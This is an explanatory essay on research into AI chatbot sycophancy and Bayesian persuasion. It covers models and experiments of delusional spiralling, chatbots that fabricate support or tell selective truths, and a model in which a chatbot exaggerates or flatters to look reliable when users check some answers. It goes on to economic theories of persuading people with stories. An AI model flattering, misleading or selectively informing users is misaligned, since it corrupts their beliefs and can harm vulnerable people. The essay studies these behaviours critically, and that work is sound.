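On average, these users learned how sycophantic their chatbot was. If it fabricated support most of the time, they came to discount what it said and stayed near 50% confidence in the vaccine's safety. If it was more often impartial, they grew confident that the vaccine was safe. Catastrophic spirals were much rarer than among naive users at every level of sycophancy, but still occurred. With the fabricating chatbot, they were significantly more common than with an impartial one when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell when π was 0.6 or higher,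 because such constant agreement let users detect the sycophancy.

With the factual chatbot, the rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the impartial level when π was 0.2 or higher. This chatbot never lied, yet it was more dangerous to informed users than the one that could make things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications.

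Suppose the user in the model has drifted into saying only "dangerous", and the chatbot supports her 64% of the time. She would see this rate if the vaccine were safe and the chatbot always sycophantic, but also if the vaccine were dangerous and the chatbot sycophantic in one round out of six. She can't learn which is true by continuing the same conversation.

The user could find out which case she is in by arguing the other side. If she said "safe", the chatbot would support her 84% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. In the model, however, the probability that she states an opinion equals her confidence in it, so as she becomes surer, she argues the other side less often and sees less of the evidence that would correct her.

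### A limit on how often informed users spiral

The second section's limit of 1/99 was for an informed user's final belief. The same limit applies when counting users who reach 99% confidence in the falsehood at any moment in a long conversation, as Chandra and colleagues do, even though that sounds easier to reach than a final belief of 99%.

Let O be the odds that the user gives to "dangerous" against "safe". A message m multiplies these odds by P(m | dangerous) / P(m | safe). Since the vaccine is in fact safe, each message arrives with probability P(m | safe), and the average of her new odds is

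Σ P(m | safe) × O × P(m | dangerous) / P(m | safe) = O × Σ P(m | dangerous) = O

An informed user's odds on the falsehood can rise or fall, but on average they stay the same, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can't borrow has at most a 1/99 chance of ever holding 99 dollars. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 99 dollars and would take home more than 1 dollar on average, so the game would not be fair. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939. An informed user who starts from even odds (1 to 1) therefore has at most a 1/99 chance, or about 1%, of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood (99 to 1), however long the conversation lasts.

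The calculation of the limit assumes that the user's probabilities for the messages are correct. The naive user's probabilities are wrong, so the limit doesn't protect her. The limit does apply to an informed user who is unsure about π, but again only on average over the values she considers possible, so the rate can be higher at a particular level of sycophancy. For example, her prior gives a 20% probability to π being between 0.5 and 0.7. If every real chatbot fell in that range, the limit for her would be five times as high, or about 5%.

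The simulated rates were well below that. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the axis of the chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, compared with 60% on the chart for naive users. With 10,000 conversations per setting, a difference of two or three tenths of a percentage point is statistically significant.

The paper's title says that sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiralling "even in ideal Bayesians". The effect is large for the naive user, but she is ideal only in her arithmetic, since she is certain of something false about the chatbot and no evidence can change her mind about it. The claim is true for the informed user, but the effect is small. Even with an honest chatbot that the user rightly trusts, 0.7% of conversations spiral catastrophically through bad luck with the headlines.

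Chandra and colleagues reply to such doubts by citing a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a good reason to reduce sycophancy, but it is weaker support for their recommendation not to think of spiralling as the result of insufficient vigilance, because vigilance prevents most spiralling in their own simulations.

Real users who become suspicious don't always recover. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. A Bayesian user might also keep spiralling if she still underestimated the sycophancy, but other factors may also have contributed in these two cases.

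*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had caused them psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. In the simulations, an informed user could easily detect a fabricating chatbot that flattered this often. But 21.2% of the chatbots' messages also misrepresented the chatbot as sentient, and conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed affection or romantic interest. The simulations include neither of these patterns, since the simulated user cares only about a yes-or-no fact and always leaves after 100 rounds. The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show which of these features caused the delusions.

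### Growing confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths model a milder kind of sycophancy. Their user considers several hypotheses, picks one with probability proportional to her belief in it, and tells the chatbot which one she picked. The chatbot replies with an example that is typical of what she would see if her hypothesis were true. She mistakes it for a random example from the real world.

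They prove that such a conversation leaves the user's average belief in every hypothesis exactly where it was. If p(h) is her belief in hypothesis h, h* the one she states and d the example she receives, her average posterior is

Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′) ] × [ Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h*) ] = Σ_d p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The sum over h* is how often the chatbot actually sends each example, and the sum in the denominator is how often the user expects it. They cancel because the chatbot draws its examples from the user's own beliefs. Bayes plausibility normally means only that the user expects her updated beliefs to average to her prior, but here they actually do, whatever the truth is.

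Each user still becomes more certain. The examples have the same pattern they would have if someone had picked one hypothesis at random at the start, with the user's prior as the odds, and made it true. She gradually becomes sure of that hypothesis, so if she gave a false one a probability of 40%, she has a 40% chance of ending up convinced of it.

A chatbot that agrees more readily does move the average. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a naive user who starts at 40% for the falsehood and talks to the chatbot that always fabricates ends up convinced of it only about 26% of the time. The chatbot amplifies whichever view she already favours, which helps her here only because she started out leaning towards the truth.

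### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. The chatbot's instructions differed between groups, but all the sequences they prescribed fitted the true rule.

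| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the participant's thinking | 11.8% | |
| Confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None about which sequences to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and sees 8-10-12 will grow more confident if she thinks the chatbot picks sequences at random, because few random sequences would fit such a narrow rule. If she knows that the chatbot chose the sequence to fit her guess, she learns nothing from it. The default chatbot raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm users' guesses, and users of the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences.

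Some of the other differences are less certain. The group whose chatbot confirmed participants' hypotheses and the group whose chatbot contradicted them did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group, so the people who stayed may not be comparable. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the results show that default answers are worse than random examples for this task, but not that they are worse than thinking alone.

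### Do people's decisions move apart?

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without a chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. Some got an ordinary chatbot, and others got one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

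The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised favouring the participant's side. Yet it narrowed the gap between the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann had surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that the gap would grow. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of considerations favoured the participant's side and the gap hardly changed. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but not by enough to outweigh the effect of the information that came with it.

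Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users expect sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose one user's best guess of some quantity is +1 and another's is −1. The chatbot's own evidence points to 0, but it shifts its answer by 0.5 towards each user's view, so they hear +0.5 and −0.5. Each gives the advice a weight of one quarter. If they know about the shift, they subtract it and move to +0.75 and −0.75. Naive users take the answers at face value and move only to +0.875 and −0.875. In general, the gap changes by

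w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

where w is the weight on the advice, β the actual shift, β̂ the shift the users expect and Δμ the initial gap. Even naive users come closer together unless they underestimate the shift by more than half of the initial gap.

This differs from a spiral because the chatbot's shift stays the same size and the users consult it once. In Chandra and colleagues' model, each answer affects the next question, so a small bias can compound over 100 rounds. An average over 1,500 people could also hide a few who were badly misled.

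The evidence that people correct for sycophancy is indirect. The gap shrank by 0.29 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly and by only 0.07 among the rest, as we would expect if experience taught people to discount flattery. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight.

Participants' confidence also rose. This was partly justified, because the ordinary chatbot made their answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. On matters of preference, the more sycophantic version raised confidence further, which fits Batista and Griffiths' account better.

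### How users' checking can cause sycophancy

The models so far take the chatbot's sycophancy as given. Developers usually attribute it to training that rewards answers people like. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proposes a cause that doesn't depend on rewarding agreement. In its model, a company has advertised its chatbot's performance in one field, and a user asks about another field, where the chatbot may be less reliable. The company wants her to think the chatbot is as reliable there as advertised. Like the prosecutor, the company commits to a rule for answering, and the user knows the rule.

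Suppose a user expects some figure to be about 100, give or take 10, and the chatbot's evidence points to 110. A source as reliable as the company advertises would give that evidence a weight of 0.97 and answer 109.7. The actual chatbot can justify a weight of only 0.3, so its honest answer is 103. Because honest answers from an unreliable source stay close to what the user already thinks, answers further from her view look more reliable. If she never checks, the chatbot's best strategy is to exaggerate every departure from her view by a factor of 1.8, which turns 103 into about 105. The best factor falls to 1.19 if she checks a quarter of all answers, and is still 1.06 if she checks every answer.

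The result can reverse if she checks surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. A check tends to hurt the unreliable chatbot even when it answers honestly, because its answers are usually further from the truth. The chatbot can avoid checks by staying close to what she expects, so its best answer may be lower than 103. In one numerical example, the chance of a check rises from zero for answers that match her expectation to a quarter for very surprising ones. The chatbot then shifts about 85% of its answers towards her view and exaggerates the rest.

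Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honesty the company's best policy. They also find that sycophancy should vary by topic. It disappears where the chatbot is almost as good as advertised and where it has almost no information. In the second case, an honest chatbot would hardly depart from the user's view, so the chatbot has to exaggerate the difference to look competent.

The user in this model knows the rule but not which source she has. If she knew it was the less reliable one, she could work backwards from its answer to its honest view, because the rule never changes the order of its answers. Warning her that chatbots are sycophantic would add nothing, since she already knows how this one distorts its answers. She needs to know how reliable it is on her topic.

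Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given, and they don't test whether companies or training processes behave as the model assumes. If companies or training processes do behave that way, the choice of simulated user affects which fault a developer will find. Training a chatbot to look reliable to users who check answers at random would teach it to exaggerate, and the developer might conclude that it doesn't tend to flatter. The same training with users who check only what surprises them could make it sycophantic.

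## Can a sender change how a Bayesian user interprets facts she already has?

In the models so far, a chatbot could influence which headlines a user saw, but not how strongly she thought a favourable headline supported the vaccine's safety. A lot of everyday persuasion tries to change how people interpret evidence. An estate agent who says that houses in a street are expensive because of the local school gives the buyer a way to interpret prices she already knows. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this model persuasion and work out its limits when the sender and the user have exactly the same data.

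### The entrepreneur who says this time is different

A model here is a likelihood function, meaning a set of likelihoods for the data, one for each possible state. The sender can't change the data or the user's prior over states. He can only propose a model. The user compares it with her default model, the one she would otherwise have used, and adopts whichever makes the data more probable given her prior:

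P(data | model) = Σ P(data | state, model) × P(state)

Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this probability the model's fit. The user then applies Bayes' rule with the model she has adopted.

In their main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. His first two failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considered every success rate θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. In truth, the same rate governs all his startups, and this is also her default model. It gives the record a probability of

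∫ θ³(1 − θ)² dθ = 1/60, or about 1.7%

With a uniform prior, the predicted chance of success after s successes in n attempts is (s + 1) / (n + 2), so she gives the next startup a chance of 4/7, or 57%.

The entrepreneur wants her to be more optimistic. He tells her that he became a different businessman after the second failure, so his first two startups reveal nothing about his success rate now. This model gives the record a probability of

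∫ (1 − θ)² dθ × ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8.3%

She now counts only the last three startups and predicts success with a probability of 80%. The record is five times as probable under the entrepreneur's false story as under the truth, so she adopts the story.

His model has an advantage over the true one because he chose the break after seeing the record. Suppose he always proposes the most flattering single break that fits at least as well as the true model. The investor then predicts an average success rate of about 56.5% across all 32 possible records of five startups, weighted by their true probabilities. The correct average is 50%, which she would have predicted by keeping her default. Under Good's theorem, free information can't be expected to harm a Bayesian, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the entrepreneur has given her no information.

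### Better-fitting stories move beliefs less

The sender can't make her believe just anything. For any state, Bayes' rule gives

P(state | data) = P(data | state) × P(state) / P(data)

where P(data) is the fit of the adopted model. Since P(data | state) is at most 1, and the adopted model fits at least as well as the default,

P(state | data) ≤ P(state) / P(data | adopted model) ≤ P(state) / P(data | default model)

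The same inequality gave the prosecutor's limit of p / t on how often he could bring the judge to a given belief. Here it limits how far a belief can move once the data are in. If a model makes the data likely in every state, the data are weak evidence. For the data to be strong evidence for a rare state, the model must give them a low overall probability, which means it fits them badly.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with an investor called Pat. He thinks that 20% of managed funds are good, and he will buy one if he is at least 50% sure it is good. A broker shows him a fund that had high returns last year. Under Pat's default model, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, so 35% of all funds do. Seeing the high returns raises his belief that this fund is good from 20% to 43%, which is still below the 50% he needs to buy.

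If the broker says that good funds always have high returns and bad funds never do, her story has a fit of 20%, and Pat rejects it because his default fits better. Her best story is that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them 18.75% of the time. This story fits exactly as well as his default and raises his belief that the fund is good to 20/35, or 57%, so he buys. If he thought only 10% of funds were good, she could raise his belief to at most 33%, and no story could persuade him to buy.

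The limit is much looser for the entrepreneur, because the true model gives his record a probability of only 1/60. A story can therefore make a state up to 60 times as probable as it was under the prior. If the investor would consider any likelihood function, the entrepreneur could tell her that the best sixtieth of entrepreneurs always produce exactly this record and that nobody else ever does. This story fits his record as well as the true model does, and she would predict success with 99% probability. Few investors would consider such an odd story, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam allow it in order to find the outer limit of what a sender can achieve.

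### Why more data may not help

A longer record can make the investor easier to mislead. Any particular sequence of ten startups with five successes has a probability of 1 in 2,772 under the true model, so the limit rises from 60 to 2,772 times the prior. The entrepreneur also has more places to put the break.

A sender can reinterpret only data that are open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no story will persuade a user who has enough data with a single accepted meaning. For example, a US presidential candidate and her opponents can interpret her long political record in many ways, but no interpretation can make a 29-year-old eligible for the office.

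Data that arrive after the sender has told his story are also harder for him to explain, because he could not choose the story to fit them. In the management book *Good to Great* (2001), Jim Collins studied 11 companies, each with 15 years of exceptional stock returns, and argued that they had made a leap to greatness. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that a leap explained the returns eight times as well as a constant average did. Over nearly 20 more years, the same companies did slightly worse than the market, and for the whole period the leap fits 25% worse than the constant average. But a sender can revise his story, as Collins did in his later book *How the Mighty Fall*.

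### Rival persuaders and private messages

Suppose a second person wants the investor to keep her money. Any story that changes her beliefs fits the record less than perfectly, so a rival can beat it with one that fits better and changes them less. This continues until someone tells her that the record was bound to happen, however able the entrepreneur was. That story has a fit of 100%, and she goes back to predicting 50%, as if she had never seen the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that her prior is the only equilibrium belief if two senders want to move her in opposite directions and she is open to every interpretation. If she considers only some interpretations, competition in their simulations moves her beliefs only part of the way back to her prior.

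When senders compete over how to interpret evidence, they may only cancel its effect, even though competition to provide evidence often brings out the truth. In a trial, the jury would then reach the same verdict as if it had never seen the evidence that the lawyers can reinterpret.

An honest adviser does badly in such contests if he insists on the true model. If he wants the investor to believe the correct 57%, he could instead tell her that an entrepreneur with a 60% success rate is certain to produce this record, and that the further an entrepreneur's rate is from 60%, the less likely the record becomes. With the right numbers, this false model also leads her to 57%, and it fits the record 29 times as well as the true one. A rival could then move her only to 76%, rather than the 99% he could have reached against the true model.

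Senders can achieve more if they speak to each user privately. Suppose the broker also has a client called Oscar, who gives the fund a 40% chance of being good but believes that good and bad funds alike have high returns 64% of the time. He will accept a different story only if it makes the fund's high returns at least that likely. The broker can tell him that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 40% of the time, which raises his belief that the fund is good to 62.5%.

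If Pat hears this story too, he will adopt it because it fits better than his own, but it raises his belief only to 38%. Oscar won't adopt the story that persuades Pat, because it fits too badly. The broker can therefore sell to both in private conversations but not in a newsletter. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would buy the fund without any advice, but he would decide against it after hearing the story meant for Oscar. A chatbot that talks to each user separately avoids this problem because it can tell each one a different story.

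### A story for every outcome

Unlike the entrepreneur, who knew his record before he chose his story, the sender in *Tailored Stories* (Aina 2024) has to speak before the result is known but can offer several models at once. The user adopts whichever model fits the result best.

This lets the prosecutor exceed the 60% limit. The judge again starts with a 30% belief in guilt and convicts at 50%. A forensic test will come out as A or B. The prosecutor doesn't control the test and may not know what it measures. Before the result arrives, he gives the judge two accounts of the test.

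| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people produce | always A | always B |
| Innocent people produce | A 30% of the time | B 30% of the time |
| Fit if the result is A | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fit if the result is B | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The judge adopts the first account if the result is A and the second if it is B. Either way, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 / 0.51, or 59%, so she convicts every defendant. Bayes plausibility fails because she interprets the two results with different models.

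Even this sender faces a limit, because no model can fit every result well. For each result, the probability of some state rises by the largest factor. Aina proves that the sender can produce a set of posteriors if and only if the reciprocals of these largest factors, one per result, add up to at least 1. With n possible results, the sender can therefore raise a belief of p to at most n × p in all of them, which is 60% for the judge.

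Hearing the same two stories can move people's beliefs further apart. In Aina's election example, a politician, Bob, tells voters two stories about the vote count. In the first, the count is almost always right, and officials declare Bob the winner 99% of the time if he won and 1% of the time if he lost. In the second, officials have rigged the election against him, and they declare him the winner 1% of the time if he won and 50% of the time if he lost.

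| Voter's prior that Bob is the rightful winner | After officials declare that he won | After officials declare that he lost |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.6%, by the fair account | 82%, by the rigged account |
| 30% | 0.8%, by the rigged account | 0.4%, by the fair account |

Whatever the officials announce, voters who start above one third become surer that Bob won, and those who start below it become surer that he didn't. The voters also disagree about how the count works.

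Aina compares this with the 2020 US election, before which Donald Trump repeatedly said that officials might rig the count. In surveys, the gap between Democrats and Republicans in confidence that their own vote would be counted accurately grew from 10.9 percentage points before the election to 51.7 afterwards. This fits the comparison, but supporters of the losing side usually lose confidence in the count. The rigging story may explain why the gap was much wider than after earlier elections, but so might stronger party loyalty.

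### When full disclosure backfires

Someone who wants to inform the public has to consider how others will interpret the evidence. *Informing agents amidst biased narratives* (Jain, 2023) models a researcher who designs a study to benefit a voter and a politician who then reinterprets the result for her. The voter initially believes a strict immigration policy has a 40% chance of being good, and she will support it if her estimate rises to at least 50%. The politician wants her to support the policy whether or not it is good.

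Suppose the study reveals the truth perfectly. It produces unfavourable evidence only when the policy is bad, so the researcher's model gives that evidence a probability of 60%. The politician replies that such evidence always appears if the policy is good and two thirds of the time if it is bad. His model fits better, giving the evidence a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3, or 80%, so the voter adopts it. Her belief that the policy is good rises to 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%, and she votes for it. She now supports the policy whatever the study finds and is right only 40% of the time, whereas with no study she would have opposed it and been right 60% of the time.

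The researcher does best with a less accurate study, which also produces unfavourable evidence for half of all good policies. Unfavourable evidence then has a probability of 80% under the true model. The politician can't offer a model that makes this evidence more likely, and Jain assumes that the voter sides with the researcher in a tie, so the voter follows the evidence and is right 80% of the time.

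### Stories about causes

Another group of economists treats a narrative as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler's theory, politicians compete with such diagrams in debates about public policy. As Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe it, the theory assumes that the public prefers hopeful narratives, whereas in their own model people prefer narratives that fit the facts.

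In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) model a user who is much harder to fool. She sees the complete and true statistics for every variable the sender mentions, so he can't exploit chance patterns in a small sample. A naive user in their model accepts any causal story consistent with the statistics, and will believe that one thing causes another whenever the two are correlated. A sophisticated user accepts a story only if the statistics rule out the alternatives.

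The sophisticated receiver can still be wrong. In one example, an employee knows that people with an MBA earn more, but suspects that high earners simply choose to get one. In fact, the degree has no effect on earnings, and ability and social skills increase both earnings and the chance of taking an MBA. The business school draws his attention to a third variable, job experience, which is uncorrelated with having an MBA in general but correlated with it among people with the same earnings. Only one diagram connecting these three variables produces that pattern, and in it both experience and the MBA raise earnings, so the employee wrongly concludes that the degree increases earnings.

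His employer has a harder task, because to convince him that the degree has no effect on earnings, she has to reveal every common cause of the two, and there may be many. If she tells him only about ability, he can check that people of equal ability still earn more with an MBA, because social skills also affect both. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that a sender often needs only one or two extra variables to establish a causal link. They also prove that no sender can convince a sophisticated receiver that a causal link runs in the reverse of its true direction.

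The employee's logic is sound, but he considers only diagrams built from variables that someone has shown him. If he allowed for common causes that nobody had mentioned, the school's evidence would be inconclusive.

### Which stories do people adopt?

In *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024), participants played investors and financial advisors. Both saw ten years of successes and failures at an invented company that had changed its chief executive once. The investor estimated the company's chance of success under the current chief executive. The advisor sent the investor a story consisting of the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was high, some if it was low and some if it was accurate, and investors didn't know which kind they had.

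Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisor wanted, and moved further when the advisor's story fitted the company's record better. Advisors seem to have expected this. For example, to support a favorable view of the current chief executive, they would shift the date they gave for the executive's arrival so that more of the good years fell after it. When investors had to choose between an advisor's story and the process that had generated the data, they picked the advisor's story 49% of the time. Barron and Fries tried to protect investors by disclosing the advisor's incentives, nudging investors and giving them private information, but none of these brought the average investor closer to the truth.

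The 49% is weaker evidence against investors' reasoning than it seems, because with only ten data points the true process often fits the data badly by chance, and even a careful reasoner could easily pick the wrong story. There is stronger evidence that investors departed from Bayesian reasoning in the condition where advisors knew only the public record. An ideal Bayesian investor had nothing to learn from these advisors, yet real investors still changed their estimates. Some may have relied on the advisor to do the arithmetic, which is reasonable for people who find it hard and think the advisor might be honest.

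Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, removed the persuader. They described two models to participants and let a random draw decide which model would generate a signal. They also told participants what a Bayesian would conclude from the signal under each model, so participants only had to decide how much weight to give each conclusion.

| How participants combined the two models | Share of answers |
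|---|---|
| Used only the better-fitting model | about 33% |
| Weighted the models by their original probabilities, ignoring fit | 18% |
| Used only the worse-fitting model | 12% |
| Followed Bayes' rule | 8% |

Aina and Schneider think that most people who used the worse-fitting model had meant to pick the better-fitting one. They also paired each person's answers to the two possible signals. In half of the pairs, both answers were above the prior or both were below it, which violates Bayes plausibility. The most common rule was still to use the better-fitting model, even when the experimenters added a third model that gave the correct Bayesian answer.

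People handle causal diagrams less uniformly. According to Burkovskaya and Starkov, an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen found that some participants chose the diagram that best fit the data, while others prepared for the worst case. Aina and Schneider report that Kendall and Charles found that people who saw several diagrams tended to average them.

### Is this user Bayesian?

An investor who believes the entrepreneur's account applies Bayes' rule correctly once she has a model, but she doesn't use it to choose the model. A Bayesian would give each model a prior probability, update it on the data and average the models' predictions. The investor has no prior over models. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that she behaves as if every model she has heard of were equally likely and all others impossible, and then keeps only the most probable one. She is therefore a boundedly rational user.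 A naive Bayesian user also has a false model, but she had it before the conversation began and uses it for every message.

Averaging her default and the entrepreneur's story would not be enough to protect her. If she gave them equal prior weight, the story's posterior probability would be 5/6 and she would predict 76%. The entrepreneur would still decide which alternatives to the default she considers.

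Suppose instead that, before seeing the record or hearing the pitch, she assigns a 90% probability to "no change" and 2.5% each to a change after the first, second, third, or fourth startup. Bayes' rule then gives the following.

| When his success rate changed | Prior | Probability of the record | Posterior | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 1.7% | 79.7% | 57% |
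| After the first startup | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 67% |
| After the second | 2.5% | 8.3% | 11.1% | 80% |
| After the third | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 75% |
| After the fourth | 2.5% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 67% |

Weighted by the posteriors, her prediction is about 61%. The entrepreneur's story is now more than four times as probable as before, but still unlikely. His pitch then doesn't change her prediction, because she has already considered the story and he knows no more than she does. If he privately knew of a change, his words could be evidence, and the earlier results on information would apply.

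Aina proves that such a user always satisfies Bayes plausibility, because averaging over several models is equivalent to using one mixed model for every result. If the voter who gave Bob a 70% chance of being the rightful winner also gives the fair account a 90% probability and the rigged one 10%, her belief rises to 97% when the officials declare that he won and falls to 21% when they declare that he lost.

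### What the protection demands

The investor had to think of the possible stories in advance. Five models were enough because she allowed for only one change. If his success rate could have changed after any combination of the first four startups, there would be 16 models, and with a record of 20 startups there would be 524,288. Stories about his partners, his industry or the economy would add more.

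She also needs a reasonable prior over the models. If she had given each of the five a probability of 20%, she would have predicted 74%, close to what the entrepreneur wanted. A user who gives sudden changes too much prior probability will often see ones that never happened, but she will miss real ones if she rules them out.

The hardest case is a plausible story she had never thought of. She has to give it the probability it would have deserved before she saw the data, although she already knows how well it fits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that even social scientists struggle with this, and that experimental economists only fairly recently began to register their hypotheses in advance.

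General suspicion is easier but less precise. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a receiver who marks down the fit of any model that serves the sender's interests. To resist the entrepreneur, the investor would have to mark his story down by more than 80%, which would also make her reject many true stories. She would do better to ask what he would have said about a different record. If he had failed three times and then succeeded twice, he could have said that he changed after the third failure, and that story would also have fitted that record five times as well as the truth.

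## Are users who update incorrectly easier to persuade?

The investor who adopted the entrepreneur's story was easier to mislead than a Bayesian, but other mistakes make people harder to mislead. A judge who never changes her mind reasons very badly, yet no prosecutor can persuade her. A judge who believes whatever the latest report states will convict whenever the prosecutor wants. Most biases lie between these extremes, and whether they help the sender depends on the bias, the decision and what the sender wants.

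### A fixed error in the posterior

Kamenica and Gentzkow's graph still works for many biased users. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a user whose belief depends only on her prior and on what the correct posterior would have been. Call the correct posterior ν and the belief she actually forms D(ν). D is her distortion function, and the sender knows it. He can therefore plot his payoff against ν instead of against her belief:

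v̌(ν) = v̂(D(ν))

He then stretches the string over this new graph as before, because the correct posteriors still have to average to the prior, however the user updates. If his payoff also depends on the facts, he calculates that part using ν, because he is Bayesian himself.

The method applies whenever, given the user's prior, her belief after a message depends only on how probable the message is in each state relative to the other states. She doesn't have to calculate the correct posterior and then distort it. The method therefore covers a Bayesian whose prior differs from the sender's, like the bureaucrat in Alonso and Câmara's example, but not correlation neglect, in which a user counts copies of one report as separate evidence.

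Two kinds of distortion will do for most of what follows. A conservative user moves only part of the way from her prior p to the correct posterior:

D(ν) = χp + (1 − χ)ν

Here χ is the share of the distance that she fails to cover. The other kind is a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, with one parameter for the prior and one for the evidence:

P(state | message) ∝ P(message | state)^β × P(state)^α

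Bayes' rule is the case where α = β = 1. If α is below 1, the user gives her prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. If β is below 1, she underreacts to the evidence, and if it is above 1, she overreacts.

### Biased judges

Suppose again that 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts if her belief in guilt is at least 50%. If she moves only halfway from prior to posterior, the correct posterior has to reach 70% before she convicts, because 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. The prosecutor can then get at most 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of defendants convicted, instead of 60%.

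Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect. If α = 0 and β = 1, the limiting case of Grether's rule, the judge considers only the evidence and ignores the fact that most defendants are innocent. A report that is equally likely for the guilty and the innocent then raises her belief in guilt from 30% to 50%, and she convicts everyone. She would acquit if she received no report, but De Clippel and Zhang point out that even an empty message can change a biased user's belief.

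| Judge | Correct probability of guilt at which she convicts | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Moves halfway (χ = 1/2) | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| Moves a quarter of the way (χ = 3/4) | never | 0% | 70% |
| Partly neglects the base rate (α = 1/2) | 40% | 76% | 54% |
| Ignores the base rate (α = 0) | 30% | 100% | 30% |

With Grether's rule, the prosecutor can accuse a share (3/7)^(α/β) of innocent defendants, so the result depends only on the ratio of α to β. A judge who underreacts to evidence with β = 1/2 gives the same results as the judge who moves halfway, and one who overreacts with β = 2 gives the same results as the judge with α = 1/2.

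The judges who neglect the base rate would do better to ignore the report and acquit everyone, which is right 70% of the time. Good's theorem doesn't protect them, because it assumes correct updating. But the judge who moves halfway is right more often than the Bayesian judge, because she is harder to convince and the prosecutor has to give her better evidence.

Base-rate neglect doesn't always help the sender either. If 70% of defendants were guilty and the judge convicted only when she was at least 80% sure of guilt, the sender could get at most 87.5% of defendants convicted by a Bayesian judge, but only about 81% by the judge with α = 1/2. Because she gives the base rate too little weight, she is too slow to believe a defendant is guilty when guilt is likely, and too ready to believe it when guilt is unlikely.

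### The customer with a grudge

The same protection can work for a shopper. In another of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, a firm decides what to reveal about a product, and a customer buys it if she expects it to be worth at least as much as her alternative. Suppose the product's value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the alternative is worth 0.6. The firm does best by recommending the product whenever its value is above some cutoff. The cutoff is 0.2 for a Bayesian customer, because products above 0.2 are worth 0.6 on average. She buys 80% of the time and averages 0.6, the same as she would get by ignoring the firm.

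Now suppose she has a grudge against the brand. Whatever she learns, she puts 40% weight on a fixed view that its products are worth 0.3, and 60% on the correct expectation. She will buy only if the correct expectation is at least 0.8, since 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6. To persuade her, the firm must therefore recommend only products worth more than 0.6, which are the ones she should buy. Her average payoff rises to 0.68, the highest any customer could get.

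A grudge stops helping the customer if her fixed view has a weight above 57%, because no evidence would then persuade her and she would be back at 0.6. A customer biased in the brand's favour does worse than the Bayesian. If she gives a weight of 25% to the view that its products are worth 0.9, an empty advertisement is enough to make her buy, and she averages 0.5.

The grudge helps the customer only if the firm adapts its message to it. If a consumer magazine published the exact value, the Bayesian would average 0.68, while the customer with the grudge would refuse everything below 0.8 and average 0.66.

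### Why no ranking of biases exists

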